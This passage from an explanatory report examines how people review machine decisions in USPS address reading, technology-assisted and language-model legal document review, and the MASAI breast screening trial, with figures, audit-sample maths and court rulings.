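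In January 2026 Amazon announced that it would close all its Go and Fresh shops, saying it had not yet found a distinctive enough customer experience with "the right economic model" for large-scale expansion. It had 57 Fresh shops and 15 Go shops according to Newser's *Amazon Gives Up on Its Go, Fresh Stores* (2026), though Fortune (2026) counted 14 Go shops. The shops' Just Walk Out technology remained in use elsewhere. By then other businesses were using it in more than 360 places, up from around 140 in April 2024, and Amazon had installed it in break rooms at more than 40 of its North American warehouses.

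Many of the remaining sites are small shops in places such as stadiums, airports and hospitals, where customers buy a few things and care about speed. Fewer items per sale should also mean fewer doubtful receipts, although Amazon has published no figures to confirm this. A stadium owner can recover the cost of the system from extra sales during short breaks in play, even if it saves little on staff. A supermarket would recover much less of the cost of the same cameras, retraining and review, because a cashier's time is a modest part of a large bill.

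## Reading addresses at the United States Postal Service

The United States Postal Service (USPS) has used human fallback since 1991, when it began sending operators in distant offices images of the addresses its machines could not read. Unlike Amazon, it has often published how much work reaches those operators. The figures run from the 1990s, when 55 offices did the work, to 2024, when a single office in Salt Lake City had just over 700 staff.

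### From envelope to barcode

A sorting machine scans each envelope, and software finds the destination address and reads the ZIP code. If the software also reads the rest of the address with high confidence, it can produce a longer, more exact code, as *A survey of modern optical character recognition techniques* (2014) explains. The machine prints the code on the envelope as a barcode, which later machines use to sort the letter. One USPS reader handles up to 45,000 pieces an hour.

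The machine rejects a letter if the software can't read the address in the time the letter takes to travel from the scanner to the sorter, according to *A Fault-tolerance Linguistic Structure for Distributed Applications* (2016). USPS therefore has a second system, the remote computer reader, for difficult addresses. It uses the same basic technology but has more time for each image, according to *Postal Service* (1995), a report by GAO, the agency that audits federal spending for Congress. The remote reader looks for a match in a database of American addresses.

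If it finds none, the plant sends the image to a remote encoding centre. An operator there, called a keyer, types enough of the address to identify the destination. The letter stays at the plant, which prints the barcode when the answer comes back. Srihari and Setlur, in *Pattern Recognition at the US Postal Service*, list typical causes of failure, such as illegible or missing parts of an address and letters that are misaligned with the envelope's window.

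Keyers averaged 879 images an hour in 2022, or about one every four seconds, according to The Postal Record (2022), the magazine of the letter carriers' union. In the mid-1990s, GAO estimated that keying cost $28.18 per 1,000 images in the centres that USPS ran itself. In a press release from the early 2000s, USPS put the cost of sorting by hand at more than $55 per 1,000 letters, against about $5 by machine. Keying an address and then sorting the letter by machine therefore cost roughly $33 per 1,000, though the keying and sorting figures are several years apart.

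### Better software and fewer handwritten letters

Keyers handled 19 billion images in 1997, the busiest year, and 2.4 billion in the year before February 2013, according to USPS's *Technology Enhancements Prompt Postal Service To Close Wichita Remote Encoding Center* (2013). The Salt Lake Tribune's *The first and last of its kind* (2016) reports 2 billion for 2015. The 2024 figures come from USPS's *The Postal Service's digital detectives are marking a milestone*, an article for employees.

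| | 1997 | About 2012 | 2015 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centres | 55 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Images a year | 19 billion | 2.4 billion | 2 billion | about 840 million (2.3 million a day) |
| Addresses machines could read | fewer than half | 98 percent of handwritten letters, 99.5 percent of printed ones | 99 percent of letters, 80 percent of packages | about 99 percent |

USPS attributes the closures to both better software and a big decline in handwritten letters. Until about 2004, better software can account for the whole fall in keying. Srihari and Setlur, whose university helped to develop the software, report that between 1996 and 2004 the remote reader's success rate rose from 35 to 90 percent and the number of pieces that needed a keyer fell from 24 billion to 6 billion a year. The 24 billion figure is hard to reconcile with the 19 billion that USPS gives for its peak year, but both sources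 show a steep fall.

According to Srihari and Setlur's figures, the failure rate fell by 85 percent, from 65 to 10 percent, while keying fell by 75 percent. If both figures cover the same mail, the remote readers had about 60 percent more letters to read in 2004 than in 1996, probably because USPS was still installing the system in 1996. The success rate rose sharply for both handwritten and printed addresses, so any shift toward printed addresses would explain only part of the overall improvement. Tech Monitor, a technology news site, reported that the system could read 2 percent of handwritten addresses and 35 percent of printed ones in 1995, and 86 and 93 percent by the time of a later upgrade.

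After about 2012, the published rates are too coarse to separate the effect of better software from that of less handwriting. A rate published as "99 percent" could be anything from 98.5 to 99.5 percent, and there are three times as many failures at 98.5 percent as at 99.5. A decline in handwriting reduces keying even if the software stays the same. At the rates in the table for about 2012, 1.25 percent of letters need a keyer if half of them are handwritten, but 0.65 percent do if a tenth are.

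The Postal Record credits better software for a drop from 4.7 million images a day in 2021 to 3 million in 2022. Changes in letter-writing habits are too slow to explain a fall of more than a third in a year on their own, although a drop in parcels after the pandemic may have contributed. The decline may since have levelled off. The centre's operations manager told CBS News, in an interview quoted by The Sun, that the centre had processed about one billion pieces in the previous year.

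### Read rate and accuracy

A read rate measures coverage, the share of addresses for which the software produces an answer, right or wrong. If the software misreads an address without detecting the mistake, the letter gets the wrong barcode and no keyer sees it. Suppose the machines read 99 percent of a million letters and get 1 percent of those readings wrong. Keyers would see 10,000 letters, and another 9,900 would leave the plant with the wrong barcode. If only 0.1 percent of the readings were wrong, 990 letters would leave with the wrong barcode, but the read rate would still be 99 percent.

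Engineers measure the read rate and the error rate separately. *Testing and Evaluation of Real-Time Address Recognition Systems*, by Lawson, Setlur and Govindaraju, describes a plan for a test with a million images of handwritten mail from at least 120 of the 251 sites that had remote readers. Engineers can find the read rate just by counting the answers. To find the error rate, people have to work out the correct barcode for each image, so the plan was to do this for a random sample of 100,000. Two people could label the same image, and a third could settle disagreements.

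To save time, labellers could also start from the software's answer and correct it where necessary. However, automation bias may lead them to accept wrong answers, which would make the software look more accurate than it is. Lawson and colleagues call for a very low error rate but give no figure.

USPS's announcements about the encoding centres give read rates but no misread rate. In its press release on the early-2000s upgrade, USPS promised to cut errors by up to half but did not give the starting rate. The Code of Federal Regulations requires USPS to report acceptance rates and the cost per image, which measure workload and expense. The closest available figure is in *A Fault-tolerance Linguistic Structure for Distributed Applications*, which puts the error rate of postal address readers at less than 1 percent for printed addresses. That figure is not specific to USPS and does not cover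 handwriting, which is harder to read.

The missing figure matters because software can raise its read rate by accepting less certain answers. USPS seems to have anticipated this problem in a 1999 contract to upgrade its remote readers. *Postal Service's upgrades of electronic mail readers exceed target goals* (Mayer, 1999) reports that the contract offered incentives for reading more than 75 percent of handwritten mail and for reducing errors.

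Information about keyers' mistakes is also poor. In 1995, GAO found that a programme for measuring errors at contractors' centres was not yet in use at USPS's own centres. GAO also warned that output figures could be misleading because plants sometimes asked for only part of a barcode, which was quicker to key but made later sorting more expensive. By 2022, keyers took speed and accuracy tests twice a week.

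Read rates also depend on which mail is counted. Mental Floss' *How Do Postal Workers Decipher Sloppy Handwriting?* reports a total of more than 160 billion pieces of mail a year. The 2.4 billion images escalated in about 2012 were about 1.5 percent of that total. But the total includes mail that arrived with a barcode, so the escalation rate was higher for addresses that a machine had to read.

In July 2025 a manager at the Salt Lake City sorting plant said that about 75,000 of its 3 million daily pieces were too hard to decipher at first, according to CBS News' *When the USPS can't decipher bad handwriting*. That is 2.5 percent, compared with the unreadable share of about 1 percent that USPS had given the year before. USPS's *On the Job* reports that the encoding centre serves 300 plants, so 2.3 million images a day would average fewer than 8,000 per plant. A second automatic reading probably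 resolves most of the 75,000, unless the Salt Lake City plant is far from typical.

### Why addresses suit human fallback

Address reading largely avoids the base rate problem, because almost every envelope has an address. A machine that reads nine addresses in ten correctly and sends the tenth to a person therefore removes nine-tenths of the manual keying.

The software can also check its reading against the address database. A wrong digit will often produce a house number that does not exist or a ZIP code that does not fit the city, and the failed match sends the image to a keyer. The check misses errors that match a different real address. Some readings match more than one address. In an example from Srihari and Setlur, a letter to 123 Main St could belong at 123 Main St N or 123 Main St S. USPS planned to try a commercial database that included residents' names, which could settle such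 cases.

Keyers need only the image to read an address, and each image takes a few seconds and costs about 3 cents. By Chow's rule, a review this cheap is worth paying for even when the software has only a small chance of being wrong.

Mistakes also usually do little harm. The written address stays on the envelope, so a letter carrier who receives a misdirected letter can notice the mistake and send it on. Lawson and colleagues list extra processing and damage to the reputation of the post as the consequences of a misread. Most misread letters probably just arrive late, though a late medicine or ballot can do more harm. Carriers handle mail after the software has cleared it, so they find some misreads without an audit.

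### Closing 54 centres

USPS did not know how soon it could do without keyers. In 1991 it decided to hire contractors for the work, partly because it expected better software to phase the work out. By 1995 it had no phase-out date and planned up to 75 centres, which GAO estimated would need the equivalent of at least 17,000 operators. Later announcements described the centres as having been temporary from the start, which fits the 1991 plans better than the 1995 plans.

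The Postal Record says there were about 32,000 keyers at one time. This figure is higher than GAO's estimate, probably because many keyers worked part-time. After a dispute over the use of contractors, USPS agreed with the postal workers' union to employ the keyers itself. Career staff would work 30 percent of the hours, and temporary staff with lower pay and fewer benefits would work the rest. In 1995 temporary keyers earned $9.74 an hour and career keyers started at $11.44.

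At first USPS reduced the workforce by not replacing people who left. By 1999 the work was shrinking too fast for that to be enough, and USPS planned to close nine centres, as Mayer reported. Ten years later it had closed 50, according to USPS's *Technology Enhancements Prompt Postal Service to Close Glendale Remote Encoding Center* (2009). It chose which to close based on their running costs, when their leases ended and whether other centres could take on their work.

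The Glendale centre in Arizona had 227 career employees and 500 temporary ones. USPS gave them 13 months' notice, reassigned the career staff to other postal jobs and offered the temporary staff advice on finding work elsewhere. In 2013 it did the same for 417 career and 380 non-career employees in Wichita, Kansas, with at least six months' notice. The temporary staff therefore bore most of the risk of unemployment, and the announcements do not show how many of them found other jobs.

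Because the closures took about 15 years, USPS could see how far the workload had fallen before it cut more staff, which rapid cuts do not leave time to do.

### The last centre

The Salt Lake City centre was the first to open, in 1994, and has been the only one left since the Wichita centre closed. It took on difficult work from other centres as they closed, including change-of-address mail and addresses from less familiar places. Its keyers also process parcels and customs declarations, and have labelled images for AI.

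Barbara Batin, the centre's manager, told The Postal Record that machines took the easier mail and left keyers with images that needed a little more time. Some senders from abroad put the lines of an address in the wrong order. One envelope, addressed to "The yellow house across from the gas station and next to the drugstore", had a ZIP code, so the keyer sent it to the local post office, hoping somebody there would recognise the house.

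Keyers have not become slower overall, however. Keyers employed by USPS averaged 729 images an hour in GAO's 1994–95 figures and 879 in 2022. Many of the centres were new in 1995, and keyers may since have gained experience and better tools. The mix of work has also changed, so harder images may still take longer. But the comparison suggests that an organisation should measure how long escalated cases take before assuming they will slow reviewers down.

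In the early years, each USPS terminal handled mail from one city, and keyers had to move between rows of desks when another city's mail built up. Now a keyer at any terminal can process images from anywhere in the country, which helps the centre cope when one plant has a surge.

Having only one centre also makes a breakdown more serious. "We're a single point of failure," Batin told The Salt Lake Tribune. The centre has three internet providers on separate fibre lines, according to Hackaday, a technology site. Spare staff are harder to arrange. Over Christmas 2015, when the centre had more than 1,600 employees, many worked 12 hours a day, six days a week, for almost a month. In 2022, it was still hiring 100 more keyers, although the number of images was falling.

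Batin said that Canada Post once sent representatives to study the system, then decided to require customers to print their addresses instead. She doubted that USPS would do the same, because she thought its customers valued handwritten letters.

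## Legal document review

In an American lawsuit, each side can demand documents from the other before trial, in a stage called discovery. Lawyers check whether each document is responsive, meaning that it fits the other side's request. They also check for privilege, which lets a party withhold things like its lawyers' advice. Responsiveness can be a matter of judgment, so two careful lawyers may disagree about the same email.

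For decades, law firms had teams of lawyers read every document. *Technology-Assisted Review in E-Discovery Can Be More Effective and More Efficient* (Grossman and Cormack, 2011) describes a common assumption that this method was the easiest to defend in court. Rule 37(a)(4) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure treats an incomplete answer as a failure to answer, but Rule 26 limits discovery to what is proportionate to the case and requires a lawyer to certify that the response follows a reasonable inquiry.

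Reading every document became harder to afford as email replaced paper. A 1972 case involving IBM concerned 17 million pages, according to Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues in *Artificial Intelligence in Document Review*, and the defendants in a later antitrust case gathered the equivalent of 80 million pages. In Lawson v. Spirit AeroSystems (2020), a company collected 322,524 documents and produced about 24,000, at a total cost of about $792,000, or $33 per document produced. The court awarded about $398,000 for the 3,621 hours lawyers spent reading. An older article, Bloomberg Law's *Under Fire*, put review at 50 to 90 percent of all discovery costs.

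### How technology-assisted review works

In technology-assisted review, lawyers label some documents as responsive or not, and a classifier trained on those labels ranks the rest. People then read from the top of the ranking until a stopping rule is met, and nobody reads the documents below that point. Unlike Postal Service reviewers, who receive the cases software can't resolve, these reviewers read the documents ranked most likely to be responsive.

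Early systems learned once, from a fixed set of examples. In continuous active learning, each reviewer's decision goes back into the training data, and the classifier ranks the unread documents again. Tredennick reported that a 2014 comparison by Grossman and Cormack found continuous learning far more effective than the two standard early methods.

A team from the University of Waterloo used a version of this process in 2009. They first searched for relevant documents by hand and labelled about 12,500, at 22 seconds each. They trained a classifier on those labels, using software originally developed to filter spam, and read about 50,000 highly ranked documents at roughly 3 seconds each. They then decided where to stop by estimating the proportion of documents at each score that were responsive. The work took 118 hours and covered four requests.

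Reviewers need a formal stopping rule because they are poor judges of how much they have missed. In a 1985 study by Blair and Maron, skilled paralegals searched with keywords until they believed they had found 75 percent of the relevant documents, but on average they had found 20 percent. Most of what they retrieved was relevant, so they saw no sign of a problem.

One rule is to stop when the yield is so low that finding another responsive document isn't worth the cost. If only 20 of the last 1,000 documents were responsive, the team is reading 50 documents to find one, so at 1 dollar a document, each additional one costs 50 dollars or more. Alternatively, the team can set a target for recall, the field's word for sensitivity, and read until it estimates that it has reached the target.

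A low yield can also mean that the classifier has missed a whole group of relevant documents. If executives used a code name for a deal and no labelled example contained it, the emails containing that name could all rank near the bottom, and the team would discover this only by reviewing low-ranked documents.

### The 2011 study

Grossman, a lawyer, and Cormack, a computer scientist at Waterloo, compared assisted review with manual review using data from a 2009 exercise organised by the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a research programme of the US government's standards institute. The collection held 836,165 emails and attachments from Enron, the energy company that collapsed in 2001. Lawyers wrote a mock complaint and seven requests for documents. Eleven teams took part. The study used the results of two, Waterloo and the search company H5, which together covered five of the requests.

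For manual review, the study used the decisions of law students and professional reviewers who had labelled a sample of about 7,000 documents so that TREC could score the teams. Grossman and Cormack used the sample to estimate how those reviewers would have done on the whole collection.

| Subject of request | Recall, assisted | Recall, manual | Precision, assisted | Precision, manual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
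| Prepay transactions | 77.8% | 75.6% | 91.2% | 5.0% |
| Transactions under an accounting rule | 67.3% | 79.9% | 88.4% | 26.7% |
| Financial forecasts | 86.5% | 25.2% | 69.2% | 12.5% |
| Destruction of documents | 76.2% | 36.9% | 84.4% | 25.5% |
| Fantasy football and gambling | 76.1% | 79.0% | 90.7% | 89.0% |
| Average | 76.7% | 59.3% | 84.7% | 31.7% |

People on the assisted teams read 1.9 percent of the collection on average, and never more than 4.1 percent. The difference in average precision was far too large to be due to chance. The difference in average recall was not statistically significant, and it came entirely from two requests on which the manual reviewers did badly.

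The manual reviewers had low precision mostly because so few documents were responsive. For the request about prepay transactions, the published figures imply that about 2,500 documents were responsive, or 0.3 percent of the collection. They also imply that the reviewers wrongly marked about 36,000 others as responsive, which is only 4 percent of the non-responsive documents. Waterloo's team also relied on people to judge every document it produced, but they never read most of the collection, so they had far fewer chances to make the same mistake.

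### Objections to the study

TREC set the "correct" labels by starting with the manual reviewers' decisions and letting the competing teams appeal those they disagreed with. A senior lawyer, the topic authority, settled each appeal, and every decision that nobody appealed counted as correct. The teams therefore chose which of the reviewers' decisions the authority checked. A responsive document that both the reviewers and the teams missed counted as non-responsive, which made everyone's recall look too high.

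Grossman and Cormack argue that, if anything, the process favoured manual review, because a reviewer's mistake counted as correct whenever the teams failed to notice it. They found a few such mistakes. But the topic authority had also advised the teams during the exercise, while the reviewers had only written guidelines. A team that asked good questions could learn how the authority would rule on borderline documents. This advantage may have been small, since the guidelines were detailed and sometimes named transactions that the teams had to discover themselves.

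Grossman and Cormack examined 211 of the reviewers' misses to see whether they were just differences of interpretation. They classed 65 percent as plain errors, such as missing an email whose author planned to be "shredding" until 11 a.m. Another 31 percent went against the guidelines, and only 4 percent were debatable. This is fair evidence that tired or hurried people miss obvious documents, but Grossman and Cormack did the grading themselves, and Cormack had worked on Waterloo's entry.

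They also knew from the start that they had chosen the most effective entries. They applied a statistical correction for picking 2 teams out of 11, and the gap in precision remained, but the correction does not make the two teams typical. The study shows that assisted review can match or beat manual review when experts run it, but not how an average law firm would do with the same tools.

Disagreement between reviewers limits any study of this kind. Researchers measure agreement by dividing the number of documents both reviewers mark as relevant by the number at least one of them marks. When two professional teams reviewed the same 5,000 documents from the merger of Verizon and MCI, this overlap was 28 percent. With so little agreement, recall measured at 75 percent against one lawyer's labels could be much higher or lower against another's.

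### How courts came to accept it

Andrew Peck, a magistrate judge in New York, was apparently the first judge to approve the method. His case was a workplace discrimination suit in which the employer held over three million potentially relevant items, according to Quimbee's *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe*. Peck (2012), in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe et al*, described computer-assisted review as "judicially-approved for use in appropriate cases", provided that lawyers designed a suitable process and tested its quality. His opinion cited the 2011 study, which he had commented on in draft.

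In 2015 Peck wrote in another case, Rio Tinto v. Vale, that it was now "black letter law" that courts would permit the method if the party producing documents wanted to use it (Berman, Ghavi and colleagues, 2026, *When the AI Is the Reviewer*). Disputes moved on to how a party should test its results. Ahmadia and colleagues cite a 2018 ruling in City of Rockford v. Mallinckrodt on the value of sampling discarded documents, and a 2024 order in litigation against Uber that required the parties to disclose their recall but set no minimum. They also complain that federal courts have rarely defined a successful search in terms that other litigants could use.

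### The audit sample

When review stops, most of the documents in the collection are still unread. In an elusion test, lawyers read a random sample of these documents and count the responsive ones to estimate the elusion rate, which is the share of unread documents that are responsive. An organisation that takes no such sample has no good estimate of what it misses, and neither does a bank that stops sampling payments below its alert threshold.

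Suppose a share p of the pile is responsive. The chance that a random sample of n documents contains no responsive document is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5 percent:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or approximately 3 ÷ n.

If lawyers read 1,500 discarded documents and find nothing relevant, the upper bound is therefore about 0.2 percent. In the running example, the classifier leaves 892,000 cases unflagged each day, so a rate of 0.2 percent would mean about 1,800 missed cases. With 9,000 real positives caught, a sample with no misses shows only that sensitivity is probably at least 83 percent.

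The example actually has 1,000 missed cases a day. A sample of 1,500 would contain none of them about 19 percent of the time and one or two more often than not. With two, the upper bound would rise to about 6.3 ÷ n, or about 3,700 missed cases.

The sample needed to rule out a given number of misses is

sample size ≈ 3 × discarded documents ÷ largest acceptable number of misses.

When responsive documents are rarer, fewer misses are acceptable, so the sample has to be larger. The next table is based on a collection of 1,000,000 documents, of which the team discards 900,000. The team wants to show with 95 percent confidence that the discarded documents include no more than a tenth of all responsive documents.

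| Base rate | Responsive documents | Largest acceptable number of misses | Sample size, if it contains no responsive document |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 100,000 | 10,000 | 270 |
| 1 percent | 10,000 | 1,000 | 2,700 |
| 0.1 percent | 1,000 | 100 | 27,000 |

Each tenfold drop in the base rate requires a sample ten times as large. These sizes are minimums, because a single responsive document in the sample raises the upper bound. Even if the review had missed only half the acceptable number of responsive documents, the sample would contain none of them just 22 percent of the time, so a careful team would plan for a larger sample.

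A limit on the elusion rate, the share of discarded documents that are responsive, means little without the base rate. In James v. Cerebras, a California case, the parties agreed in July 2026 to a maximum elusion rate of 3 percent, according to eDiscovery Today's *Comprehensive ESI Protocol Includes Hyperlinked Files, Generative AI and More* (2026). If 1 percent of a collection is responsive, a party could discard all of it and still meet that limit, with an elusion rate of 1 percent. Recall, the share of all responsive documents that the party found, is a better test. The party can estimate it by dividing the number of responsive documents it found by the sum of that number and the elusion rate times the number of documents it discarded.

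### Language models as reviewers

A language model can judge documents from written instructions, without labelled examples. In June 2026 the American law firm Redgrave LLP published a comparison of this approach with older software. The comparison used about 45,000 documents from a public archive on the opioid industry and counted a document as responsive only if it concerned compliance with rules on drug marketing and controlled substances. Cameron reports in *Gen AI TAR* that a language-model tool called aiR found 88 percent of the responsive documents and took 18 hours of one lawyer's time. A team of 24 people using active learning found 64 percent and took 1,123 hours. The model's precision was lower, at 29 percent compared with the team's 39 percent.

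Cormack and Grossman (2026) reanalysed the data in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery* and concluded that the tools were about equally good. The 64 percent figure counted only documents that the older software had ranked highly and a contract reviewer had then confirmed, while no reviewer had filtered the language model's choices. They recalculated recall with and without the reviewer's check.

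| Recall | Software decides alone | Contract reviewers must confirm |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 88 percent | 59.5 percent |
| Active learning | 97.2 percent | 64 percent |

The 97.2 percent figure makes the older software look better than it was, because by then it had passed 34,409 documents to the reviewers, about three-quarters of the collection, and only about 9 percent of those would have been responsive. Cormack and Grossman's conclusion rests more on their finding that the two tools' results were within the margin of sampling error at similar levels of precision.

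Cormack and Grossman also trained their own method on 2,000 of the contract reviewers' labels. It roughly matched the language model and ran in seconds on an ordinary computer, once the documents had been converted into a suitable form. They could not compare costs because Relativity, which sells aiR, declined to tell them what it charges. Both the original comparison and the reanalysis cover only one collection and one set of instructions to the model, and Cormack and Grossman have an obvious interest in how their own method performs.

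The human team ran a standard elusion test, sampling the documents it had left unread, and estimated that it had found 100 percent of the responsive material. An expert who read a random sample of 1,000 documents from the whole collection found 73 responsive ones. The published percentages imply that the software had passed about 71 of these to the reviewers, who had rejected about 24. The elusion test could not detect those mistakes because it covered only unread documents. To measure the combined errors of people and software, an organisation has to sample all cases, including those its reviewers dismissed.

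Reviewing a sample of all documents takes a lot of reading when positives are rare. With 73 responsive documents, the 95 percent interval for the human team's recall ran from 52 to 75 percent. At a base rate of 1 percent, the expert would have had to read 7,300 documents to find as many.

The expert's labels were not entirely stable either. The researchers showed him the model's explanations for 151 documents where its label differed from his or the call was close. He then changed ten from non-responsive to responsive and six more to borderline. Cameron notes that nobody checked whether these changes corrected mistakes or whether he had just found the explanations persuasive. The researchers showed him explanations only for documents he had rejected, so they could not learn whether reading them would also have led him to reverse correct decisions.

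### The rulings of 2026

Winston & Strawn's *Guardrails Before Greenlights* (January 2026) found no authority declaring language models a reasonable way to decide responsiveness. On 30 June 2026, Laurel Beeler, a federal magistrate judge in California, ruled on such a use in Schulte v. LinkedIn, an antitrust case. LinkedIn had told the plaintiffs that Relativity's aiR would make the final decision on 204,444 documents and that people would check samples from each category. According to ComplexDiscovery's *Federal magistrate judge treats LinkedIn's Relativity aiR workflow as TAR*, Peck, now in private practice, and a colleague call the ruling the first federal decision to accept a language model in that role.

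The acceptance was largely tacit, because the plaintiffs never objected to using the model. They did object to LinkedIn's plan to narrow the collection with 25 keyword searches before running the model, and they asked for its elusion estimates and error rates. Beeler ruled against them on both points. She allowed the searches because running the model on everything would have meant processing several terabytes of data. But a document that matches none of the 25 searches never reaches the model, so sampling the documents the model rejects cannot find it.

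Beeler refused to order disclosure of the error rates because the plaintiffs had not identified a specific deficiency in what LinkedIn had produced. Two days later, another judge in the same district ordered Uber to give the Federal Trade Commission a random sample of training documents that its reviewers had marked non-responsive, as Berman and colleagues report. In James v. Cerebras, the parties had agreed in advance to sample the discarded documents and log changes to the model's instructions.

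A British tribunal was more cautious in Gormsen v. Meta in December 2025. It said AI-assisted review was neither experimental nor generally inappropriate when it supports human review under rigorous checks, but questioned whether language models could handle the size and complexity of that case.

### Why the method suited lawsuits

The set of documents is mostly fixed before review begins, so drift is a minor problem and nobody can rewrite an old email to get past the classifier. Lawyers also often have weeks to do the work, so if an audit finds too many responsive documents in the discarded pile, they can retrain the classifier and read further down the ranking.

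The law also requires reasonable effort. A lawyer who signs under Rule 26(g) certifies a reasonable inquiry, which has never required reading every document. Ahmadia and colleagues advise litigants that no review is perfect or has to be. A party can therefore defend a recall of 75 or 80 percent if finding the rest would cost more than it is worth to the case, especially since reading every document might do no better.

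The opponent has a strong reason to look for mistakes, while the reviewing party may benefit if its review misses a damaging email. The opponent can negotiate for an audit at the start or ask a judge to order one. After Schulte, though, an opponent that failed to negotiate for an audit may have to show a gap in the documents produced before it can see the error rates, and only the reviewing party has the discarded documents. The opponent can still look for emails that refer to missing attachments, threads that break off, or messages that a third party produced and the reviewing party did not.

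## Breast cancer screening

A search for a lawsuit can be good enough even if it misses a fifth of the relevant documents, but a tumour missed in breast cancer screening can grow until the woman's next appointment, often two years later. European guidelines therefore recommend that two radiologists read every mammogram (breast X-ray).

Researchers have tested two ways of using software to reduce radiologists' workload. In one, a radiologist still reads every examination, and software selects which ones get a second reader. In the other, nobody reads the examinations that the software rates as low risk. The evidence for keeping at least one reader is much stronger, because it includes a randomised trial of about 106,000 women.

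### Double reading

Two radiologists look at each woman's images and decide whether to recall her for further tests. In Sweden, either of them can refer a difficult case to a consensus meeting, where two radiologists decide together. Most recalled women do not have cancer.

The second reader finds few extra cancers for the time spent. Lång (2023) cites a meta-analysis in which double reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than single reading, or one more for about every 2,300 women whose mammograms were read twice.

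### How the MASAI trial worked

The Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) took place at four sites in southwest Sweden between April 2021 and December 2022. Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*. Of the 106,106 women who came for screening, 172 declined to take part. A computer randomly assigned the other 105,934 to standard double reading or to reading with AI support.

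In the AI group, a program called Transpara gave each examination a score from 1 to 10. Its developer had calibrated it so that roughly a tenth of examinations would get each score. One radiologist read the examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10.

Radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 to 10, the software also marked suspicious areas, but radiologists were told to turn on the marks only after reading the images without them. This was sensible, since wrong suggestions can mislead radiologists. They were also told to recall women in the top 1 percent of risk unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

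A person therefore read every examination, and a radiologist could recall a woman whatever her score. The software controlled only whether a second person also read the examination. When it failed to produce a score, as happened with 368 examinations, the trial's rule was to use standard double reading.

### Results

The table combines Hernström and colleagues' figures with the trial's main results from *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). Brackets contain 95 percent confidence intervals.

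| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| False alarms | 772 | 765 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 6.4 (5.7–7.1) | 5.0 (4.4–5.6) |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 (1.23–1.92) | 1.76 (1.42–2.15) |
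| Sensitivity | 80.5% (76.4–84.2) | 73.8% (68.9–78.3) |
| Specificity | 98.5% (98.4–98.6) | 98.5% (98.4–98.6) |

Radiologists made 44 percent fewer readings in the AI group. That is close to the most this design can save, because using one reader instead of two for every woman would cut readings by about half. Radiologists in the AI group also found 76 more cancers, an increase of 29 percent (confidence interval 9 to 51 percent), with only seven more false alarms.

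The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening doesn't detect and doctors diagnose before the next round or within two years. The rate was 12 percent lower in the AI group, but the confidence interval runs from 35 percent lower to 18 percent higher, so the trial doesn't establish that AI support reduces interval cancers. The researchers designed the trial to test for non-inferiority, meaning that they wanted to rule out an increase of more than 20 percent, and they narrowly did so.

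Sensitivity in this trial is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. The published rates imply about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other group. If the AI group had also had 93, its sensitivity would still have been 78.4 percent. About two-thirds of the improvement therefore comes from the extra cancers found at screening, and about a third from the smaller number of interval cancers.

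MASAI avoided the rise in missed cases that comes from having people check only what a classifier flags. The radiologist could find a tumour that the software had scored as low risk, and the software could highlight one that the radiologist might have overlooked. The trial changed both the number of readers and the information they had, so it can't show how much each change contributed.

Radiologists also rejected most of the software's warnings. The software gave its highest score to 7.2 percent of the examinations, but radiologists recalled only 2.1 percent of the women in the AI group. Even in the very highest-risk group, where recall was the default, they recalled 38.9 percent. Without their judgment, there would have been far more false alarms.

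The increase in detection was 20 percent among the first 80,000 women and 29 percent overall, so it must have been much larger among the last 26,000. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists were learning to use the software. Chance could also explain some of the difference.

### What MASAI leaves open

MASAI did not measure deaths. Finding tumours while they are small should save some lives, and the AI group had fewer interval cancers larger than 2 centimetres (38 compared with 48). But these numbers are small, and Gommers and colleagues report them only descriptively.

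Overdiagnosis, finding a cancer that would never have harmed the woman, is harder to rule out. Including interval cancers, doctors diagnosed about 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the other, although random assignment should have made the true numbers similar. AI support may have found some of the 65 extra cancers one screening round early. Others may be harmless, and some of the difference may be due to chance. Harmless tumours found at screening would also raise the measured sensitivity, since each one counts as a correct detection.

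The types of cancer give mixed evidence. Each group had three of the lowest-grade cancers that had not spread beyond the milk ducts, the type most likely to be harmless. Among invasive cancers, however, the largest increase was in the lowest grade, from 67 to 100. An expert panel, in *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, took the predominance of small invasive tumours as a sign of real benefit. Later screening rounds would provide a better test, because the AI group should then have fewer cancers if the software found them early.

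The trial's published results do not show whether the system saves money. The AI group needed about 0.92 fewer readings per woman, so on reading costs alone, the system would save money only if the software cost less per woman than about nine-tenths of a reading. A full calculation would also include the cost of treating the extra cancers detected and any savings from treating them earlier.

The results apply to one version of one program, used with one make of X-ray machine. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared that version with a newer one. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5 percent of the cancers that screening had detected, compared with 87.1 percent for the older one. Both versions gave the top score to about 45 percent of interval cancers. An update can therefore change which women get a second reader without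 helping to find the cancers that radiologists miss.

Other countries may get different results. Swedish radiologists recall few women, and most of the 16 in the trial read more than 5,000 examinations a year. When researchers ran a Google system at 12 sites in Britain's National Health Service without letting it affect care, its threshold needed recalibrating because the images differed from earlier ones, according to *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*. In Denmark, however, AI-assisted reading found one more cancer per 1,000 women and reduced recalls by 20.5 percent and readings by 33.5 percent, according to *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*. The Danish study did not assign women at random, so other changes could account for part of the difference.

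### Decision referral

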